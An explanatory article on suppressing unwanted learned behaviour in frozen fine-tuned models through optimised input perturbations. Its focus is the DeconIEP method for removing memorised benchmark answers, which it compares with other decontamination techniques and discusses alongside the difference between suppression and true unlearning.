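# Removing learned behaviour from fine-tuned models with input perturbations and frozen weights

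## How a change to the input can alter what a fixed model does

An input perturbation is a set of numbers that a developer adds to a neural network's input to change its output without changing the network. Security researchers first studied perturbations as attacks, and later work used them to repair models. If a fine-tuned model has learned something its owner does not want, such as memorised test answers, a private fact, a bias or a habit of unsafe replies, a suitable perturbation can keep that behaviour from appearing.

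A company that cannot or will not retrain such a model still controls the model's input. OpenAI dealt with a mild case in spring 2026. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. GPT-5.5 had the same habit. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) in the company's Codex coding app included an instruction not to mention such creatures unless the query clearly called for it. That instruction changed the model's input but not its weights. The methods described below work similarly, but they use numbers found by an optimisation procedure, which need not correspond to any sentence.

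People leave a model's weights fixed mostly for practical reasons. Retraining billions of weights takes specialised hardware and a lot of energy, as Ye, Cai and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a survey of ways to adapt fixed models. A customer who rents a model through a provider's interface may also have no access to its internals.

### Learning δ instead of θ

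A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, written collectively as θ. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient, then repeats. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, usually much shorter, on narrower data such as a company's support conversations.

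Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model). Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on those lists. For an image classifier, the corresponding input is the list of pixel values.

The calculation that yields a gradient for every weight can also yield one for every input number. A developer can therefore hold θ still and adjust the input. The result is a frozen model, one whose weights the method never changes, together with a learned change to the input, written δ. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Forget Vectors at Play*, which applies the idea to image models, set the two options side by side. In slightly simplified notation:

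Weight-based unlearning: choose θ to minimise F(θ) + λR(θ).

Input perturbation: choose δ to minimise F(δ) + λR(δ), with θ fixed and δ within some limit.

F is the forget loss, averaged over a forget set of examples on which behaviour should change. It is high when the output f(x + δ) still shows the unwanted behaviour. R is the retain loss, averaged over a retain set of examples on which the model should behave as before, and λ sets how much R counts. The forget loss can take several forms, such as rewarding any answer other than the old one, or rewarding closeness to the outputs of a reference model that lacks the behaviour or has less of it. The second form provides a target rather than only an answer to avoid, but it requires access to a reference model.

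A universal perturbation uses the same δ for every input. In an instance-adaptive perturbation, a small network or a search computes a new δ for each input.

The main saving for the owner is having fewer values to learn. Their number depends on the size of the input, as Ye and colleagues note, and hardly at all on the size of the model. Computation falls less than the number of learned values does, because each gradient step for δ still runs the whole network forwards and backwards.

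### Three kinds of limit

Without a limit on δ, the optimiser could make it so large that the user's input no longer affects the model's output. Methods differ considerably in how they prevent this.

One way to limit δ is to cap each coordinate so that no entry exceeds a perturbation budget ζ in absolute value. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, set ζ = 0.001 on token embeddings in their work on memorised test answers. A developer can enforce the cap by clipping δ after every step, or by learning an unrestricted number u for each entry and using ζ·tanh(u), which always lies between −ζ and ζ.

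Another choice is to penalise the total size of δ. The optimiser then minimises F + λR + μ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries and μ is the weight of the penalty. No entry has a maximum, so δ can be large if it lowers F + λR by more than it raises the penalty.

The remaining option is to limit the number of learned tokens. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned embedding vectors placed before the user's text, and these vectors need not match any real words. Twenty such vectors in a model of width 4,096 contain 81,920 learned numbers, compared with roughly eight billion weights in the model. The number and position of the vectors are restricted, but the size of their values is not. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), an early study of the technique, notes that a longer prefix has more trainable parameters and so more expressive power. Its main method also supplies learned vectors to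 the model's later layers, and restricting these vectors to the input embeddings significantly reduced performance.

Prefixes have a further limit that is unrelated to parameter count. In the attention step of a language model, each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a prefix mainly re-weights the original mix and adds its own contribution, whose share shrinks when the user's text is long relative to the prefix. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) demonstrates a limit of this kind of steering, using a model that had learned to predict tosses of coins with uniformly random bias. When the model was adapted to a setting with only two possible coins, soft prefixes improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. Fine-tuning the weights is more flexible because it can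 change how the model updates its internal state after each toss.

Some perturbation methods set no hard cap on the size of δ. Sun and colleagues only penalise the size of their forget vectors, and the 2018 work that started this line (described below) states that the magnitude need not be constrained. A tight cap keeps inputs close to the kind the model was trained on. Without one, δ may move them far from that kind, and the main protection against side effects is then the retain loss, which is measured only on the examples the developer collected.

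### How far a small change can push a score

It may seem odd that changes of one part in a thousand could matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard explanation, which needs only a weighted sum. Let a model compute a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding δ gives

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ,

so the score moves by w·δ. Under a cap ζ, the largest upward move comes from setting every entry of δ to ζ with the sign of its weight, and the largest downward move from the opposite signs. Either way the shift is at most

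ζ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If a token has 4,096 coordinates, the weights average 0.02 in size, and the cap ζ is 0.001, the largest shift in the score is 0.001 × 0.02 × 4,096, or about 0.08. A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 times as many coordinates, so under the same cap the largest shift is about 8 if the tokens' effects add. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives a certain answer, a shift of 0.08 changes those odds by about 8 per cent, and a shift of 8 changes them by a factor of nearly 3,000.

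The direction has to be learned, because random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has size 0.02, random changes of plus or minus 0.001 across all 409,600 coordinates typically move the score by about 0.013, roughly 1/640 of what the best choice achieves. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a chosen direction on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

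Replacing the cap on each coordinate with a size penalty gives a different δ for the same score. Minimising w·δ + μ‖δ‖² gives δ = −w/(2μ), so each coordinate moves in proportion to the size of its weight, whereas the cap makes every coordinate move by the same amount.

Real networks are not linear, so the example gives only a sense of scale. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by tracing the pieces that a straight line through the input space crosses. An ordinary input and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear along the gradient direction than along a random one. This is a good reason to find δ in many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one.

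In the linear case, a universal perturbation δ shifts the score of every input by the same amount, w·δ, because this term does not contain x. Suppose a model gives a memorised answer whenever its score is above zero, and a prompt from the forget set scores 5 while a prompt from the retain set scores 3. Any shared δ that brings the first score below zero also brings the second below −2. A shared δ cannot single out individual examples within a class because it cannot change the order of their scores, but it can lower the class's score for every input, which may be enough when the whole class must be removed.

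Nonlinearity is one way round this. A common type of unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If two inputs produce sums of 2 and −1, the outputs are 2 and 0. A shared δ that lowers both sums by 2 makes both outputs 0, so only the first output changes. Layers of such units let one δ affect different inputs very differently, though not necessarily in the way the developer wants. More direct remedies are a gate, which is a classifier that selects the inputs to perturb, and an instance-adaptive δ, which varies with the input.

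### Where the idea came from

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, showed that a single shared δ can make a classifier perform a new task without changing its weights. They tested six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In the simplest task, the networks had to count the squares, from one to ten, in a small picture at the centre of a large image, with the learned δ filling the frame around it. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. All six networks counted correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. With other frames, the same networks recognised handwritten digits with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 59 to 69 per cent accuracy.

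The program amounted to a change in the bias of the network's first layer, the constant that the layer adds to its sums. Elsayed and colleagues point out that in a linear model, such a change could favour one class or another but could not alter how the model processes the picture. Their results therefore depend on nonlinearity. They also depend on training. When the networks had random weights, five of the six reached only 10 to 45 per cent accuracy on the digits, though the other reached 93 per cent. The team could not tell whether the failures came from a limit on what the program can express or from an optimisation that got stuck.

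The imagined user of the method was an attacker, such as one who makes a photo service solve CAPTCHAs. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) used it for a benign purpose and without access to the model's internals. They changed the program slightly in random directions, compared the resulting losses, and estimated the gradient from the differences. They adapted two commercial image services to classify autism spectrum disorder from brain-connectivity data, for less than $24 in total.

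Neither study explained why reprogramming fails when it does. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, offered an account that carries over to any universal perturbation. They approximate the loss on each example as linear near the unmodified input. If gᵢ is the input gradient for example i, and g is the average of these over all examples, then the average loss changes by δ·g. This is the linear example again with g in the place of w. The best δ under a cap ζ sets each entry to ζ with the sign opposite to that entry of g, and the average loss falls by

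ζ × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|),

where the sum runs over the d coordinates of g. A large average gradient therefore means a large possible gain. More input dimensions help, and so does agreement among the examples. If one example's gradient is (1, 0) and another's is (−1, 0), the average is zero and a shared δ gains nothing, however easily either example would yield on its own.

Zheng and colleagues use an alignment score r to measure how much individual gradients cancel when averaged. The score is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the average gradient divided by the average L1 norm of the individual gradients. It is 0 when the gradients cancel completely and 1 when they do not cancel at all. The name "alignment" is a little misleading, because gradients at right angles can also score 1. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) average to (0.5, 0, 0.5) with no cancellation. A shared perturbation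 requires gradients that do not push the same coordinate in opposite directions.

One study covered 14 reprogramming tasks and three network designs. Networks trained on ImageNet reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on both Arabic and Chinese digits. A small network trained on Chinese digits reached only 19 per cent on Arabic ones, even though its original task should have been closer to the new one. Similarity between the old and new tasks made no visible difference to accuracy. Frame size had some effect, and for one network, accuracy on Arabic digits rose from 76.5 per cent with the smallest frame to 90.1 per cent with the largest. Alignment, measured by r, mattered most and had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

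That figure uses r measured after the program was finished. When measured beforehand, r had no significant correlation with success and was above 90 per cent in two of the tasks that later failed, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. For removing behaviour, the analysis suggests that a universal δ should work better on a forget set whose members share something, such as a class or a style of reply, than on a set of unrelated memorised facts.

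### Suppression and removal

Even if the optimised perturbation δ makes the behaviour disappear from every test, the weights are unchanged, so setting δ to zero restores the original model, including the behaviour. This is suppression rather than removal, because the weights still support the behaviour even though it no longer appears in the deployed system.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should be kept for procedures whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a retraining baseline, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. They write that methods that leave the weights unchanged act as "external filters rather than removal of learned information". However, their definition allows comparing outputs instead of weights, so a frozen model with a good δ could come close to the baseline on a given range of prompts. Anyone who obtained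 the weights could still run the model without δ, with its full memory intact. Sun and colleagues explicitly set aside a related case, in which an adversary deliberately cancels the forget vector.

Whether suppression is good enough depends on the purpose. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts unlearning methods by what they are intended to do, classes learned changes to prompt embeddings as suppression. The survey suggests that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. Suppression is acceptable for a company with a goblin problem, but probably not for one that has received a valid request to erase somebody's records. If a company publishes its weights, a perturbation δ offers little protection.

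Removing a learned behaviour requires a change to the weights, but many such changes fall short of removal. Ren and colleagues review evidence that methods meant to erase knowledge from the weights may, in practice, only suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning, from behavioural suppression at the bottom to equivalence with a retrained model at the top, and places most gradient-based unlearning at the bottom.

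The absence of a behaviour on a test is weak evidence that it has been removed, whichever method suppressed it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that report which features an input contains. It does not count a rise in a suppressed output as recovery unless the output also distinguishes inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not, because a crude adjustment could raise the output for every input. If the recovered output makes this distinction, the network still held the information while the output was suppressed.

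## Undoing memorised test answers with bounded embedding noise

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to measure and compare models. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes some of those questions or close variants. The model can then answer from memory, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. In January 2026 Chai and colleagues proposed DeconIEP, a method for recovering the score the model would have had without the leak. A separate network perturbs the embeddings of each test question, tailoring the perturbation to that question, while the model's weights and the question's wording stay the same.

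Suppressing the memorised answers is enough for this purpose, because only the test score matters. The fair score is harder to determine, because a single fine-tuning run can leave a model with both memorised answers and real skills.

### Ways for a test question to leak

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, had at least one, as did 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder benchmark. Developers usually screen training data for strings of text that match the test. No single screening method the team tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

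*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the remedy that each one defeats. It finds that keeping a test set secret prevents only direct leaks, where the questions themselves enter the training data. A model may also have been trained on the documents used to write the questions, on later news that reveals how a forecasting question turned out, or on so many similar questions that it recognises the template. An agent with web access may look up the answers during the test, in which case a perturbation has no memorised answer to suppress.

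Chai and colleagues work with three levels of contamination, all of which they introduce through fine-tuning:

- **Exact contamination:** the training data contains copies of the test questions.
- **Semantic-level contamination:** the training data contains questions with the same meaning as the test questions but different wording.
- **Domain-level contamination:** the training data contains other questions from the same benchmark, but none of the test questions.

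The definition of domain-level contamination is broad enough to include training on the official training questions that come with many benchmarks, a practice developers generally consider fair.

An evaluator could instead detect the leaked questions and drop them, but Chai and colleagues show why this works poorly when many questions have leaked. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of leaked questions correctly and 50 per cent of the others, and the detector misses 14 per cent of leaked questions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Those error rates are roughly what the team measured for Min-K%, which checks whether a model gives fairly high probability to even the least likely words of a text. If 500 of 1,000 questions have leaked, the filter keeps 450 clean questions and 70 leaked ones, and the model scores 55 per cent. If 900 have leaked, it keeps 90 clean questions and 126 leaked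 ones, and the model scores 73 per cent. Filtering also changes the benchmark, so the new score can't be compared with older ones.

### From question to perturbation

DeconIEP is meant for a model fine-tuned from a known checkpoint, such as a public release of Llama 3. That checkpoint serves as the reference model. It has the same architecture as the fine-tuned model and was probably trained on less of the benchmark.

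The perturbation comes from a generator G, a four-layer Transformer (the type of network that language models use). It reads the embeddings e(x) of the question and produces one raw vector for each token. A tanh cap then holds every number in those vectors within the perturbation budget ζ (0.001 in the main experiments):

δ(x) = ζ·tanh(G(e(x))).

Chai and colleagues prefer tanh to clipping because it is smooth, which makes training more stable.

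Each training step for the generator has four parts:

1. Pass a batch of questions through the generator and add the resulting δ to their embeddings.
2. Run the contaminated model on the perturbed embeddings and the reference model on the original ones.
3. Measure how far apart the two output distributions are.
4. Send the gradient back through the frozen contaminated model to the generator, and adjust only the generator's weights.

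The team trains on 400 auxiliary questions from the same benchmark as the leaked ones, but separate from the test questions. That is a small sample of MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, but nearly half of TruthfulQA, which has 817. The target is the reference model's answer, right or wrong, so the method does not use the answer key for these questions.

The loss has two terms:

λ_KL·KL(p_con ‖ p_ref) + λ_CE·CE(p_con, y_ref).

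Here p_con is the output distribution of the perturbed contaminated model, p_ref is that of the reference model, and y_ref is an answer sampled from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p_con·log(p_con/p_ref) over all possible outputs. It is zero when the distributions are equal and large when the contaminated model gives high probability to an output that is unlikely under the reference model. The cross-entropy (CE) is −log p_con(y_ref), which is large when the contaminated model gives low probability to the reference model's answer. Chai and colleagues include this term to stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions.

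At test time, the generator runs once on each question, and the contaminated model answers from the perturbed embeddings. This step does not use the reference model.

The generator is small compared with the model it treats, but it is still large. Its default width equals the length of the model's embeddings, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. At that width, standard attention layers alone have about 300 million weights. DeconIEP therefore loses much of the saving in learned values that a single shared δ or a soft prompt offers, in exchange for adapting to each question.

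### What the bound covers

Accuracy has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps as answers flip from wrong to right. The KL divergence has a useful gradient, and Chai and colleagues prove that this divergence limits the difference in score.

Let p and q be the answer distributions of two models on one question, and give each answer a mark between 0 and 1. The expected marks of the two models cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so over a whole benchmark

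score gap ≤ √(K/2),

where K is the mean KL divergence per question.

For example, suppose a contaminated model gives a memorised answer probability 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01, while a clean model gives the memorised answer 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. The expected marks differ by 0.57. The KL divergence is 0.77, so the bound is 0.62, quite close to the actual difference. Smaller bounds require much smaller divergences, however. A bound of 0.10 requires a mean divergence of 0.02, and a bound of 0.01 requires 0.0002.

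This result does not directly apply to the generator, because K is the divergence from the clean model on the test questions, whereas training reduces the divergence from the reference model on the auxiliary questions. The bound also concerns expected marks when a model samples its answers. Many evaluators count only the most likely answer, so a tiny change in probabilities can change the mark a lot. If two models split their probability 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between a right and a wrong option, their expected marks differ by at most 0.02, but under this scoring one gets full marks and the other none. Chai and colleagues present the bound only as motivation, not as a guarantee for their algorithm.

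### Results on three models

The experiments use instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, and two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional fields, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer wrongly because of false beliefs. For each benchmark, the team fine-tuned every model on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and replies, mixed with a small set of leaked questions from that benchmark. Each leaked question appeared 1, 3 or 5 times. A clean version of each model had the same amount of fine-tuning on OpenOrca alone.

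Two measures summarise the outcome, and lower is better for both. Residual contamination is the absolute difference between the treated model's score and the clean model's score on the contaminated test. Benign utility drop is the absolute change the treatment causes in the contaminated model's score on the other benchmark, which did not leak.

The contaminated Llama 3 model scored 0.986 on TruthfulQA questions it had been trained on three times, compared with 0.536 for the treated model and 0.474 for the clean model. The leak had therefore raised the score by 0.512, and the perturbation removed 0.450 of that, or 88 per cent, leaving a residual contamination of 0.062. On paraphrases of the same questions, the perturbation lowered the score from 0.981 to 0.519, compared with 0.467 for the clean model.

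With the same budget of 0.001, the method worked less well as repetition strengthened memorisation. The table shows scores on leaked TruthfulQA questions before and after treatment.

| Model | Clean model | Seen once | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.474 | 0.900 → 0.517 | 0.986 → 0.536 | 0.995 → 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.555 | 0.866 → 0.618 | 0.976 → 0.620 | 1.000 → 0.790 |
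| Mistral | 0.287 | 0.890 → 0.366 | 0.976 → 0.533 | 0.995 → 0.595 |

The perturbation worked least well on Mistral. After three exposures, Mistral's treated score was still 0.246 above the clean model's, so the perturbation had removed less than two thirds of the inflation. On leaked MMLU questions, though, its treated score came within 0.007 of the clean model's.

The perturbation worked less well for Llama 3 on MMLU. After three exposures, the treated model scored 0.741 on the leaked questions, compared with 0.576 for the clean model. On paraphrases it scored 0.537, slightly below the clean model's 0.565. The 0.204 gap between original and paraphrased questions suggests that the perturbation left a good deal of word-for-word memory in use, even though it suppressed the leak's more general effects.

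### Other ways to suppress the answers

Chai and colleagues compared DeconIEP with four earlier methods that also leave the weights alone.

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TED, which works on the model's outputs. A model that has memorised an answer tends to repeat it almost word for word across samples. TED therefore takes many samples, discards those within two token edits of the model's most likely answer, removes duplicates and scores the rest. Dong and colleagues developed it on programming and maths problems, where a correct answer can take many forms. On a multiple-choice question, removing the memorised option may remove the only correct one. This probably explains why, on TruthfulQA questions that Mistral had seen five times, its score with TED fell to 0.086, below the clean model's 0.287.

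ITD rewords questions that the model has probably seen. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a detector picks out these questions, GPT-4 rewrites them at the same difficulty, and the detector checks the new wording, for up to three rounds. In that paper's own test, this lowered accuracy on leaked school maths problems from 40.1 to 30.9 per cent. In the comparison with DeconIEP, ITD had almost no effect, and Mistral's score on leaked TruthfulQA questions stayed at 0.976. Rewording could hardly have lowered that score, because Mistral also scored 0.971 on paraphrases without any treatment.

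The other two methods change calculations inside the network. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, look for neurons that respond differently in contaminated and clean models. From these, they select the neurons whose outputs can be replaced in a way that lowers the contaminated model's score but hardly affects the clean model's. During the test, they replace the outputs of about 5,000 such neurons, 1.4 per cent of those in Llama 2 7B, with the base model's outputs on the same text.

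Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) introduced attention short-circuiting in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. The technique replaces the attention weights in a chosen layer with the identity matrix, so that each token draws only on itself. Applying it to one of the later layers of GPT-Neo and Pythia models sharply reduced word-for-word recall of training text and only slightly reduced scores on general benchmarks. Menta and colleagues were studying where memorisation happens, and Chai and colleagues adapted the technique to contaminated benchmarks.

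The results for Llama 3 after three exposures show the differences between the methods.

| Method | Score, leaked TruthfulQA | Score, leaked MMLU | Utility drop, TruthfulQA | Utility drop, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.474 | 0.576 | – | – |
| No treatment | 0.986 | 0.921 | – | – |
| TED | 0.966 | 0.864 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| ITD | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Shortcut neurons | 0.818 | 0.690 | 0.057 | 0.190 |
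| Attention short-circuiting | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.105 | 0.161 |
| DeconIEP | 0.536 | 0.741 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

On leaked MMLU questions, both internal methods came closer to the clean score than DeconIEP did, but they reduced utility about four times as much. The pattern is similar elsewhere. On paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, for example, shortcut-neuron patching brought Qwen2.5 within 0.005 of the clean score, while DeconIEP was 0.101 away. But patching pushed Qwen2.5 down to 0.416 on leaked MMLU questions, below the clean model's 0.670, and its utility drops for that model were above 0.2. DeconIEP's utility drop ranged from 0.009 to 0.041 across the three models. ITD's drop was smaller still, mainly because ITD changed so little.

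With five exposures, DeconIEP's advantage on the leaked questions partly disappears. On TruthfulQA, attention short-circuiting left residual contamination of 0.115 for Llama 3 and 0.095 for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.187 and 0.235 for DeconIEP. DeconIEP does not always suppress contamination the most, so the case for it is that it does less damage for a given amount of suppression.

### Equal averages, different answers

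Residual contamination compares two averages, which can match even when the individual answers differ. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises this whole family of measures. If a treatment leaves a model's chance of a correct answer 30 percentage points too high on half of the questions and 30 points too low on the rest, the gap in average score is zero, but the treatment has not restored the model's original behaviour on any question.

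They instead sample 50 answers to each question to estimate the model's probability of solving it, and take the absolute difference from the clean model's probability. They average these differences within groups of questions that the clean model solves equally often, then across the groups. Without the grouping, a treatment that made the model fail every question would look good compared with a weak clean model, which fails most questions too.

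The choice of measure can change whether a method appears to work. Hou and colleagues contaminated Llama 2 with questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and applied LNE-blocking, which estimates how contaminated each question is and adjusts its intervention to match. LNE-blocking nearly closed the gap by the old measure, from 0.319 to 0.024, but only reduced it from 0.326 to 0.293 by the new one. Also by the new measure, TED barely reduced the gap, to 0.325, while shortcut-neuron patching reduced it to 0.248. The team's own method, RailCap, did best, at 0.191. It lowers the probability of the next token whenever the output returns to the model's most likely answer.

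Hou and colleagues did not test DeconIEP. Its loss compares distributions question by question, which should discourage errors that cancel out, but only a question-by-question evaluation could confirm that. Residual contamination can also be uninformative. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, DeconIEP's residual contamination was 0.302 on paraphrased questions seen three times. The clean model scored 0.249, so a treatment that made Mistral answer every question wrongly would have ranked better, with a residual contamination of 0.249.

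### Turning the budget up and down

Chai and colleagues varied the budget ζ by a factor of 1,000 for Llama 3 after three exposures.

| ζ | Residual contamination, TruthfulQA | Utility drop, TruthfulQA | Residual contamination, MMLU | Utility drop, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.512 | 0.000 | 0.344 | 0.000 |
| 0.00003 | 0.393 | 0.009 | 0.304 | 0.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.226 | 0.024 | 0.214 | 0.022 |
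| 0.0003 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 0.184 | 0.031 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.165 | 0.041 |
| 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

The smallest budget leaves the inflated scores unchanged. Each increase suppresses more of the inflation, and utility falls or stays level. (At ζ = 0.001, the utility drop for TruthfulQA is slightly higher here than in the main comparison, 0.038 against 0.031.) The best setting depends on the benchmark. For MMLU, going from 0.001 to 0.003 cuts the residual contamination by about four fifths and adds 0.029 to the utility drop, so the weak result for Llama 3 on MMLU may be largely due to too small a budget. Increasing the budget to 0.01 adds another 0.032 to the utility drop and removes almost no further contamination.

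An evaluator would have difficulty using such a table. Computing residual contamination requires a clean version of the model, and anyone who had one could report its score instead. Without one, the evaluator has to fix a budget in advance. The fixed budget of 0.001 left gaps of 0.007 to 0.246 on leaked questions seen three times, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Random noise with the same maximum size was much less reliable than the learned perturbation. It was sometimes competitive when ζ was very small, but as ζ grew, its effect became unstable and it harmed utility more. The direction of the learned perturbation therefore matters, as it does in the linear example.

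Chai and colleagues also checked that the perturbed question still resembles the original. For budgets up to 0.001, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings stayed close to 1, higher than the similarity between a question and its paraphrase. This shows that the embeddings moved little, but the question could still mean something different to the model, since small movements can change the output a great deal. The team acknowledges that it can't formally guarantee that every input keeps its meaning and difficulty.

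### Scale, data and an imperfect reference

With ζ fixed at 0.001, the method gave similar results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Using more auxiliary questions reduced residual contamination in all three model families, with the largest gain usually coming from the first hundred. Setting aside a few hundred questions may still be difficult for a small benchmark, since the evaluator cannot also use them in the test.

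The reference model need not be perfectly clean either. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned it on data with increasing proportions of benchmark test questions, up to 30 per cent, and the treated model's accuracy remained largely stable. This is probably because the generator learns to imitate the reference model on auxiliary questions outside the test set, so it picks up the model's general way of answering and has little opportunity to copy what it memorised about particular test questions. The team expects worse results if the reference model is heavily contaminated or if its alignment behaviour differs greatly from the evaluated model's.

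One experiment used HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, instead of question answering. Llama 3's score was too high by 0.13, 0.23 and 0.36 after one, three and five exposures. DeconIEP reduced these gaps to 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08, while TED reduced them to 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20. Utility fell by 0.01 to 0.02 with DeconIEP and by 0.03 to 0.04 with TED. This comparison is fairer than the multiple-choice one because TED was designed for this kind of task, but it covers only one model.

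DeconIEP requires access to the model's embeddings and gradients, so an outside evaluator can apply it to a model with public weights, but not to one that a company offers only through a text interface.

### Whether legitimate gains survive

The generator learns to make a fine-tuned model answer like the reference model it was fine-tuned from. But fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, and the loss has no term that distinguishes improvement from memorised test answers. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical textbooks and it then does better on MMLU's medical questions. Its answers would differ from the reference model's, and training the generator would reduce that difference just as it would for memorised answers.

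The domain-level results show that this concern is realistic. After three exposures to other TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3 scored 0.928 on questions it had never seen, compared with 0.452 for the clean model. Treatment lowered the contaminated model's score to 0.553. On unseen MMLU questions, the contaminated model scored 0.669, the treated one 0.536 and the clean one 0.549. The perturbation therefore removed most of the gain on TruthfulQA and all of it on MMLU, even though neither gain depended on having seen the test questions.

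Whether it should have done so depends on what the model had learned. Chai and colleagues' definitions treat such gains as contamination, but their appendix describes the unseen questions as "an uncontaminated proxy for benign generalization". Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues support treating the gains as contamination. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but did not improve on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. The model seemed to have become better at MuSR rather than at reasoning, but the comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing on TrueDetective throughout.

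There is also evidence of real learning. In the ITD experiments, training Llama 2 on half of the GSM8K test set raised its accuracy on the other half from 12.6 to 18.6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to general abilities such as working through a problem step by step. A fair evaluation should preserve these gains.

The comparison with a clean model is inconclusive because the clean models were trained only on general instructions, not on medicine, maths or any other field that the benchmark covers. They had few relevant gains to lose, and may have scored much like the reference model. In the shortcut-neuron study, for example, fine-tuning Llama 2 on OpenOrca raised its accuracy on a sample of GSM8K only from 18.5 to 20.2 per cent. If the clean models did score like the reference model, a treatment that turned the contaminated model into an exact copy of the reference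 model would have very low residual contamination. The result tables for DeconIEP omit the reference model's scores, so a reader cannot tell how close the treated models came to being copies. This matters because an evaluator who is satisfied with the reference model's score can get it by running that model, without a generator.

Utility dropped by at most 0.041 in the cross-benchmark test, which is good evidence that the perturbation does not damage the model's general ability to answer questions. But the generator was trained on one benchmark and the questions came from another, so the test does not measure what happens to legitimate gains in the field the generator was trained on. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning had improved the models on the second benchmark. If it had not, even a complete return to the reference model would not have lowered utility there.

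Results for shortcut-neuron patching, which also uses the base model as its guide, suggest how much accuracy might be lost. Zhu and colleagues applied it to models they had fine-tuned on GSM8K's official training questions, which is not normally considered cheating. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per cent and Mistral's from 49.6 to 45.3 per cent. The base models scored 18.5 and 40.0 per cent, so the patching erased roughly 40 per cent of the gain from ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues regard the lost points as familiarity with the format of the questions, which they think a score should not reward, but the patching still penalises developers who did nothing dishonest.

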